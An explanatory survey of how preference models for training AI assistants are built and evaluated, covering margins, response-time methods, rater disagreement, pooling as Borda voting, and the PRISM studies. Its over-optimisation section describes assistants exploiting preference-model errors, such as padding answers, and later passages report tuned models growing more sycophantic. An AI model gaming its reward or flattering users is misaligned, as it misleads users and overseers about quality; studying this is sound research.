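The margin is large for pairs with a clear winner and small for close pairs. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80 and the size of the gradient on each score from 0.31 to 0.55. The chosen answer is already ahead, but by less than the margin, so training widens the gap. The drawback is that a difference in scores no longer converts directly into the share of raters who would choose each answer.

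Meta found that the margin improved accuracy, especially on pairs with a clear winner. But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank after the team scaled up its training. Wang and colleagues got a modest gain by giving strong preferences more weight, so the strength ratings do seem to contain some information. Whether they are worth collecting may depend on how much the model can already learn from many plain choices.

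Marking how strongly they prefer an answer takes raters extra time, and one person's "slightly better" may be another's "better". *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to infer strength from information that a rating platform could record anyway, such as how long the rater took. People usually choose faster when their preference is strong. But some raters are quicker than others, and long answers take longer to read, so a fast choice alone is weak evidence of a strong preference.

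ResponseRank therefore compares times only within a group of similar judgements, such as those by a single rater. If a rater made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the method ranks them from strongest preference to weakest, fastest first, and adds a dummy entry fixed at zero to the bottom. It then trains the preference model so that the score differences between chosen and rejected answers follow this order. The dummy entry keeps the differences positive, meaning that the chosen answer should score higher in every pair. Only the order of the times matters, so an unusually long pause has little effect. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that, for a choice without timing information, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

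In tests on simulated choices, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the ordinary method with 61–83% of the data. The advantage vanished when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from those times. But the response times were simulated too, and the simulated raters made mistakes only about 8% of the time. For their test with a language model, the researchers used agreement between raters to judge how strong a preference was. A paid rater in a hurry might also choose quickly despite a weak preference, and ResponseRank would treat that preference as strong.

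### Over-optimisation

A preference model with some errors can still be useful for comparing ordinary answers, but the errors cause problems when a developer uses the model to search for the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The assistant gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The preference model ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but it mistakenly scores the bad one highest. The scores look fine on a sample of typical answers because the bad answer rarely appears.

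Suppose a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With four candidates, the bad answer appears and wins about 8% of the time. With 64, it wins about 73% of the time. The preference model is the same, but generating more candidates makes its mistake more likely to show up. Reinforcement learning has the same effect because it makes any kind of high-scoring answer more frequent. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls.

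Measuring overoptimisation with real raters takes an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the raters. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model, called it the gold model, and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained new preference models on 90,000 of those pairs. The largest new model had half as many parameters as the gold model. Finally, they optimised assistants against the new models and checked the results with the gold model.

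The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score that the assistant was trained on continued to climb. Gao and colleagues found that the shape depended on how far the assistant had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assistant's answers are exactly as probable as before and grows as they change. Writing d for its square root, the gold score followed

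- d(α − βd) when they kept the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the preference model's errors reduce it. For the best of n answers, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

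Larger preference models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the damage to two kinds of error. Random noise in the scores makes the real gain smaller than the apparent gain, but well-behaved noise never makes further optimisation harmful. The decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the training data, where a pattern the model learned no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the assistant could keep lengthening its answers past the point where it helps.

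Quality doesn't always decline, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if every score is too high by the same amount, the best-scoring answer is still the best answer, so no amount of searching does harm. It also cites work in which quality improves steadily, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers, depending on the errors in the scores.

To limit how far InstructGPT could exploit errors in the preference model's scores, OpenAI penalised it for moving away from the starting model. They subtracted 0.02 times the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer had become from that answer's score. An answer of 200 tokens, each 10% more probable than before, would lose about 0.38 points. The model could still gain by exploiting a large error, but the penalty for a big change in behaviour would outweigh the gain from a small error. In experiments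 by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't give a better gold score for the same distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the assistant changes, as Anthropic did. Meta collected them weekly for Llama 2, gathering over 1.4 million of its own. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula for reinforcement learning that splitting the same training into k rounds, with a new preference model each time, should add β·d·log k to the final gold score. By that estimate, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similarly diminishing gains in later work on repeated retraining. It also notes that over-optimisation affects methods such as DPO, even though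 DPO has no separate preference model to exploit.

Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained smaller preference models on the labels, and recorded the highest gold score each achieved when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This fitted far better than growth in proportion to the number or its square root, although the plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest preference model.

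Collecting more comparisons looks like a poor way to solve the problem. In the mathematical model that Aouad and colleagues use to explain the result, the KL divergence a developer can allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 therefore raises the limit by as much as going from 100,000 to a million. The pattern held when they added realistic noise to the labels, but they did not test human choices or an assistant actually trained by reinforcement learning.

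Both sets of experiments also leave out human raters' mistakes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold model's choice is correct by definition, so an assistant can exploit only the errors of the preference model fitted to its choices. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right, and an assistant trained on a perfect model of their choices would still learn to produce such answers.

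## What happens when raters disagree

Most public preference datasets hold one label for each pair, either because only one person judged it or because the developer merged several raters' choices before release. Any disagreement is therefore hidden. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgements behind two datasets, with support from the datasets' creators, and studied the pairs on which raters had chosen different answers.

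MultiPref has about 10,500 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts, meaning people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The 227 raters either said which answer was better, and whether it was clearly or only slightly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, also with several raters each. Its raters scored each answer's helpfulness instead of choosing between answers, so Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a clear one.

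"Diverging Preferences" (Zhang et al., 2024) calls a pair of responses "diverging" if raters picked different winners and at least one rater had a clear preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

### Why raters disagreed

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the shares below overlap and don't add up to class totals.

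| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
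| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Rater error | Mistakes in the answers that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

HelpSteer2 includes an underspecified request for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The user could have wanted the model to introduce itself as a robust and scalable server, as it did in one answer, or to show a database prompt and wait for a command, as it did in the other.

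In one disagreement over style, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, but they also disagreed about length more often than about anything else.

Some disagreements were about refusals. In one case, the user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refused and the other called it a fascinating question. Raters also disagreed about which of two refusals was better. These disagreements are much more common in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's attempts to provoke harmful answers.

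The example of error is a question about whether there is an efficient algorithm for finding a generator of a group of numbers, an element whose powers produce all the others. One answer named Pollard's rho method, which factors numbers, and the other named the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator, though factoring is at least a step in the usual method. Raters who didn't know this could only judge the answers by how they read.

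Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or interpretation of the prompt influence over 75% of cases. Their examples are convincing evidence that taste matters, but I would not rely on the 75% figure.

 

Three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Carelessness is also hard to spot by labelling pairs, because a rater who clicks at random creates disagreements that a researcher could easily attribute to style, since nearly every pair differs in length or format. Some disagreements may also arise because raters have different backgrounds or would choose differently on another day.

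### What a preference model learns from split votes

Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary Bradley–Terry preference models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair, and another on every rater's choice as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the answer it scored higher, on held-out MultiPref pairs.

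| How raters judged the pair | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Raters clearly preferred opposite answers | 82% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where they agreed. Merging the labels explains part of this, since a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote become the same training example. But training on each rater's choice instead lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair without separating them. The separation was slightly better on HelpSteer2, where confidence was 72% on pairs where raters agreed and 68% on pairs that divided them.

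A second test checked whether a small gap between two scores indicates that raters disagreed. If it does, a pair that sharply divided raters should have a smaller gap than a pair they agreed on. This was true only 44–49% of the time, slightly below chance.

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't force this result, because the best-fitting scores are equal when raters split evenly between two answers. But with only a few judgements of each pair, the model has to learn from the text which differences people disagree about, and about 10,000 pairs evidently weren't enough for that.

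The labels also give only a rough measure of how divided people are. If 70% of raters favour one answer, a panel of four will still be unanimous about a quarter of the time. If everyone favours the same answer but each rater slips 5% of the time, a panel of four will disagree on about 19% of pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated that measuring the split on a contested pair to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 judgements, depending on the split and the confidence required. Some pairs in the table are therefore probably in the wrong row, which would make the models look worse at separating the pairs than they are.

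An assistant trained on such scores will tend to learn the majority's taste and apply it to everybody. Tests that use a language model as the judge can reinforce this. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard judging prompt produced a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where raters diverged (74%) as on pairs where they agreed (73%). On ambiguous requests, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Developers could reasonably choose either policy, but an assistant that asks for clarification would score lower.

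### Pooling as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when an ordinary preference model pools the preferences of people who want different things, it ranks answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of being chosen over each of the other answers.

The proof starts from the best fit, where no small change to any answer's score can improve the fit. At that point, the number of wins the model predicts for an answer, added up over all its opponents, equals the number it actually gets. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins in total. Ordering answers by score is therefore the same as ordering them by average win rate. The result assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of drawing every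 possible pair, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Raters who choose the first answer | Best-fitting model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A wins both of its head-to-head votes, but its average win rate is 0.6, while B's is 0.7 (the average of 0.4 and 1.0) and C's is 0.2. The fitted model therefore puts B first, about 0.3 points above A, and predicts that most raters will choose B over A, when most choose A. More data of the same kind won't correct this. Shen, Yao and colleagues, in *MiCRo*, show more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error when raters fall into distinct groups.

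A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose it among the known faults of Borda counts. Still, B isn't obviously the wrong choice here, because no rater ranks it last, while 40% rank A last.

The influence of C seems harder to defend. No rater thinks C is the best answer, yet including it changes which answer the assistant learns to give. If the developer had never generated C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 and come first.

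Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so the group's favourite, A, would win. Paid raters working separately have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users might.

A Borda count also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grant benefits the 20% who need it by 10 points and harms everyone else by 1 point. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it. The researchers proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average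 benefit, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly.

Pooling raters' judgements does less damage when disagreement is similar for every answer. If raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for all answers, the fitted scores rank answers by average benefit under mild conditions. This covers ordinary slips of judgement but not the Pell Grant, which one group values far more than the other.

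The comparison with voting is also imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. Raters often compare only one or two pairs of answers per prompt, so the helpfulness model pools votes across similar answers to different prompts. The theorem is better read as a guide to which way pooling distorts the scores than as an exact forecast.

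### Keeping only the clear pairs

The simplest response is to treat disagreement as noise and drop the pairs with too much of it. HelpSteer2's main release did this, and so does *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The latter collects three to five judgements per pair and discards the pair if even the three closest are more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or some raters missed something important.

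Lin and colleagues tested a version that needs only one label per pair. They trained a preference model on Anthropic's data, used it to score both answers in every pair, and kept the clearest pairs, those with the largest gap between scores. They then trained a new preference model on those pairs and used it to train an assistant. GPT-4 compared the assistant's answers with the ones raters had chosen. For an assistant based on Llama 2, the win rate rose from 80% with all the data to 90% with the clearest 60%. For one based on Mistral, it rose from 64% to 75% with the clearest half. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they overstate the method's benefit, but even the best results from random samples of the data were much lower.

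Results generally got worse when the filter kept less than about half the data. Lin and colleagues suspect that the remaining pairs taught an oversimplified preference. The filter may also keep many pairs that people disagree about, since Zhang and colleagues found that small score gaps don't identify those pairs. Lin and colleagues checked that pairs with larger gaps got more consistent verdicts, but those verdicts all came from asking GPT-4 about each pair 12 times.

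Filtering out the comparisons on which raters actually disagreed would remove the necklace question and the video game along with the careless clicks. The preference model would still have to score answers to such requests later, and it would do so by generalizing from uncontroversial ones.

Kaufmann and colleagues kept the pairs that raters disagreed on. Using MultiPref, in which four raters judged each pair, they trained a preference model to give larger score gaps to pairs with more agreement. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 3 points higher than an ordinary model's, and it matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. But the ordinary model was trained on only one rater's choice per pair, while the new one also used the other three, so some of the gain may come from having more judgements. Using raters' own marks of "clear" or "slight" preference raised accuracy by 0.6 points,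 which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because MultiPref's raters spent part of that time writing justifications.

### Predicting a range of scores

When two scores are close, raters may all find the answers about equally good, or half may love one and half the other. A single score can't distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had the preference model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

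P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Wide distributions pull the prediction towards 50% even when the means are far apart.

One study trained preference models on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the models which goal applied to which pair. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did so for 32% when the researchers compared average scores, but for only 13% when they compared the scores at the bottom 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness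 comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

Comparing answers by the bottom of their score distributions makes sense for dangerous requests, since it penalises an answer that scores very badly by either standard. For a poem or a joke, it would let a small group of raters veto an answer that most people enjoy. The distributions show that raters disagree, but the developer still has to decide whose view should count.

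Zhang and colleagues improved on this by training the model to predict what share of raters would report a tie, a slight preference or a clear one. Their model predicted raters' choices on MultiPref as accurately as an ordinary model (66%). Given one pair of responses that divided raters and one that they agreed on, it identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time, which is better than chance but too low to rely on for any single pair. The earlier method scored 55% on that test. Its accuracy at predicting choices was only 53%, much lower than in its creators' own experiments.

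A model that predicts disagreement may be useful for finding prompts that people should look at. Zhang and colleagues applied a related model to WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some assistants had complied and others had refused, and another 8 prompts were ambiguous. Training the better models requires several judgements of every pair of responses, which adds to the cost of the data.

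### Adding margins for likely disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to avoid that cost by simulating the extra raters. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. If k of the ten votes go to one answer, the margin is

m = |k − 5| / 5

A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1 and an even split gives 0. This margin was subtracted inside the loss, as Meta did with its raters' marks, so training pushes the two responses' scores further apart on pairs where disagreement is unlikely.

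To test this, three people estimated how ten people would split between the two answers in each of 150 pairs. For requests with more than one good answer, the correlation between these estimates and the preference model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For requests with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The largest gains came on two datasets that the model hadn't trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49. On two of the four training datasets, it fell slightly. Each dataset supplied only 25 test pairs, so small changes are weak evidence. The three people were also guessing what others would prefer, and their estimates weren't checked against real choices.

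Ten answers from one language model may reflect how unsure that model is rather than how much people differ. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that simulated judgements could misrepresent groups of users. The formula also ignores which answer won the simulated vote. If all ten votes go against the human rater's choice, the margin is still 1, and training pushes harder in favour of that choice.

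### Giving each rater a parameter

All the methods so far treat raters as interchangeable. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, keep track of who made each choice. The developer first names an attribute, such as being long. Each rater k then gets a number, θ_k, for how much they favour answers with that attribute regardless of quality:

P(rater k chooses A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B))

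Here δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The method builds on DPO, so the scores r come from how much more probable each answer is under the assistant than under the starting model.

Suppose the current scores are equal and a rater's θ for length is 1. Ordinary training pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.5 whichever answer the rater chooses. With the new term, the force is 0.27 if the rater chooses the longer answer, because θ already predicted that choice, and 0.73 if the rater chooses the shorter one.

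Ferrara and colleagues first tried this on 60 simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a favoured kind of name from about 50% to at least 96%. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift, and its estimates of individual raters' biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true ones.

On MultiPref's real raters, ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens on average. BA-DPO held them to 335, removing about half of the increase. A version with one shared number for all raters held them to 341, and it did marginally better than BA-DPO on a larger model. The individual numbers are useful for describing raters, but they added almost nothing to the assistant's training, because the assistant is not told which rater it is writing for and can only learn from what the raters have in common.

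BA-DPO also captures only disagreements over attributes that the developer has declared. With length declared, it can represent a rater who likes long answers, but not one who wanted the PostgreSQL request read differently. A broader alternative gives each type of rater a full set of scores and trains a separate assistant for each type. Ferrara and colleagues ran their own implementation of such a method on the simulated raters, who belonged to three groups of 20. It put at least 54 of the 60 into one group.

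The choices show how raters' biases differ from one another, but not how biased the raters are as a whole. Adding a point to the score of every long answer and subtracting a point from every rater's θ doesn't change any predictions, so developers can't tell from the data whether raters share a bias towards length or are right that the longer answers are better. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model's answers. Developers can set a different target, but they have to decide how much of the preference to treat as bias. They also need to record who made each choice, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating those records and the estimated biases as personal data.

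## Who the raters are, studied with the PRISM participants

OpenAI and Anthropic published little about the raters who produced their early preference data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, gave 68,371 ratings to answers from 21 language models.

### Recruitment and ratings

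The researchers recruited participants in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work. For the US and the UK, they used samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran a separate study for each country and limited the number of places so that the countries with the most active workers wouldn't dominate.

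PRISM could only recruit people who had signed up to Prolific, which had about 36,000 eligible workers in the US, while all of its eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. The raters were born in 75 countries but lived in 38, and none lived in China, India, Brazil or Nigeria. Almost half lived in the US or the UK, 65% were white, 59% had a university degree, and 99% of the text is in English. Only 7% were aged 65 or over, though none of Anthropic's main raters was over 54.

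In a survey, the raters described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal assistant, and scored how much various qualities mattered to them. They mostly agreed that answers should be factual, with an average score of 89 out of 100. The average score for whether an assistant should reflect their own values was 54, with opinions spread widely on both sides.

Each rater was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides people in their community. The rater wrote the opening prompt, up to four models answered, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that raters wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two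 answers to each later message.

A slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer, and researchers can turn the scores into rankings later. But if one rater's scores average 40 and another's 70, the first may score more harshly, or the models may serve that person worse. Kirk and colleagues point out that they can't tell which from their data.

### How rankings change with the sample

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by imagining a group that starts with one model, meets a randomly chosen challenger, and switches to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins. A model's score is the share of time the group would spend with it if this process repeated forever.

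The ranking changed with the raters' birthplace. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven among people born in Asia, and the small Mistral 7B rose seven among people born in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since PRISM has only 60 raters born in Asia, not counting the Middle East, and 118 born in Africa. When the researchers drew 100 raters at random, noise was enough to spread the preference fairly evenly over the top ten models.

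They also tested how the choice of raters would affect other people. They drew panels from the US census sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and checked how various groups had rated it. Larger panels tended to pick better-liked models. Panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than panels of 100 drawn from the full sample did. Panels of 100 white raters did slightly better than mixed panels for the whole population, but worse for people who weren't white. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model won only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, usually against three others.

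*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had far more raters, with 23,404 people in the US and the UK comparing 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older.

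That is better evidence than PRISM's regional shifts, simply because there is more of it. But all three researchers work for Prolific, which supplies such participants and gains if developers want representative panels. Rankings can also exaggerate differences in taste. Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, and a small difference in preference can move a model several places when the models are that close.

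### Who rates and what they ask

Both studies let raters choose what to talk about, so if older people rate a model highly, they may have different tastes, or they may ask about subjects the model handles well.

Different groups of PRISM raters chose somewhat different subjects. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, women discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Of the links the researchers tested between personal characteristics and topics, 11% were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%.

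The subject of a conversation also affects which model raters prefer. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in those where raters could ask about anything. Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Two groups that judged responses the same way could therefore rank these models differently if one group preferred to argue about politics and the other wanted recipes.

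Kirk and colleagues partly controlled for this by ranking the models on a subset in which each rater had the same number of conversations of each type. They also looked for prompts that several people had written independently. For example, seven religious raters and seven non-religious ones asked whether God exists. In 84% of the clusters of similar prompts, the writers were at least as varied as a random draw would produce, and people still rated differently when the prompt was the same. So subject matter doesn't explain all the disagreement. But differences in ratings within a cluster need not follow age, religion or country. In the panel experiment, the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a panel picked a different model because its members had different tastes or because they had asked different things.

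The way to separate the two is to give everyone the same prompts and the same answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this at Meta, with 15,000 people whom the polling company YouGov recruited to represent the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, in a local language, and chose among four answers. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts that political scientists had found in worldwide surveys of values:

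- traditional and religious values against secular ones
- an emphasis on economic and physical security against an emphasis on self-expression.

In all five countries, the typical person was near the balanced position, and substantial numbers fell on each side of both contrasts. Nationality therefore predicted individual raters' choices poorly. Some of the spread must be due to chance, though. If the prompts were divided evenly, each person's position on a contrast is based on about seven choices, and even someone who picked at random would often end up to one side of the balanced position.

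### The PRISM raters return

In September 2025, nearly two years after the first study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original raters, from 52 countries. They paid £12 an hour to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The untuned model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. "Untuned" means that it had no training on PRISM, since Meta had already trained it on other people's preferences.
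- The pooled model was the same Llama after training with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
- The individual model also used everyone's ratings, but it learned a separate adjustment for each rater.
- The prompted model received a written description of the rater along with the request, and no further training.

The individual model's adjustment consists of ten extra input vectors, which work like ten invented words placed before the prompt. With so few ratings per person, learning them from scratch would be hopeless. The method therefore builds each rater's vectors from a shared set of components:

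e_u = w_u1·V₁ + w_u2·V₂ + … + w_uK·V_K

All raters share the components V, and only the weights w are specific to rater u. Training combined two DPO losses, one calculated with the rater's own vectors and one with a generic set, so that the model also learned what raters had in common.

Each rater completed four rounds. Three used PRISM's original conversation types, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In every round, the rater typed one prompt, saw all four models' answers and picked a favourite. The rater then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

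| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating, compared with untuned | Weekly price, compared with untuned | Average first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Most of the gain came from training on other people's preferences as well as the rater's own. Learning about the individual added only about 1.5 points to the rating. This was statistically significant, but the raters didn't clearly favour either of the two tuned models in their final rankings.

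The gap may be this small because people mostly want the same things from an assistant, or because PRISM has little data on each person, with a median of 19 comparisons. Kirk and colleagues suggest a third reason, which again involves the problem of separating raters from their questions. If people return to the same subjects, a model trained on pooled ratings can learn what the people who ask about a subject tend to like, and so adapt to them without any information about who they are.

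The tuned models also wrote longer answers, which raters favoured. For each extra 100 characters in a first answer, the odds that the rater picked it were 1.57 times as high. The tuned models' first answers were 49 characters longer than the untuned model's, which alone would correspond to odds about 1.25 times as high. The actual odds of picking the pooled model were 1.31 times those of picking the untuned one, and the odds of picking the individual model were 1.46 times as high. On this rough calculation, length could account for most of the pooled model's early advantage and a little over half of the individual model's.

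The researchers' own adjustment for length supports the same conclusion. After it, the individual model still led the untuned model in first choices, final rankings and ratings, by a smaller but statistically significant margin, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. The individual and pooled models wrote first answers of the same average length, so length probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The adjustment may also overcorrect, because some of the extra text was presumably useful.

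Kirk and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the style of the answers from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more points in a rater's score, each point of sycophancy with 2.2, and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying each style increase by its associated change in rater score suggests that the tuned models gained roughly two points by being more specific and nearly two by being more flattering and friendly. These are correlations, but they suggest that raters approved of both specificity, which is useful, and flattery and friendliness, which may not serve them well over months of use.

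Only about a third of the original raters came back, and they may like AI more than those who didn't. The share of returning raters who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But when they were shown the instructions they had written for an ideal assistant in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted.

### Answers that differ enough

Raters with different preferences can show them only if the answers they choose between also differ. Zhang and colleagues at Meta give the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some users would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious answer, raters can't choose it, however carefully the developer recruited them.

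Twenty-one language models answered the 60 prompts. In English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, in a region that covered only 41% of the people in the survey. Drawing several answers from the same model added little variety. On average, a set of four contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time.

They addressed this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", and 60% of these sets included a traditional answer. To see whether this mattered for training, they took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose whichever answer better fitted a given value, simulating a rater who consistently held that value. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved a Llama model towards the chosen value. When they trained on the deliberately varied answers instead, GPT-4o judged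 the resulting model better than the original about 70–90% of the time.

PRISM-X, however, found that training on PRISM's answers produced models that people preferred. This is compatible with the earlier result if the answers varied enough in detail, length and friendliness to teach a model about style, but too little in the values they expressed to teach it about values.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied answers to build a dataset called Community Alignment, with paid raters in the same five countries. The table shows their comparison with two earlier datasets. In the PRISM column, each set of answers counts as one comparison.

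| | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

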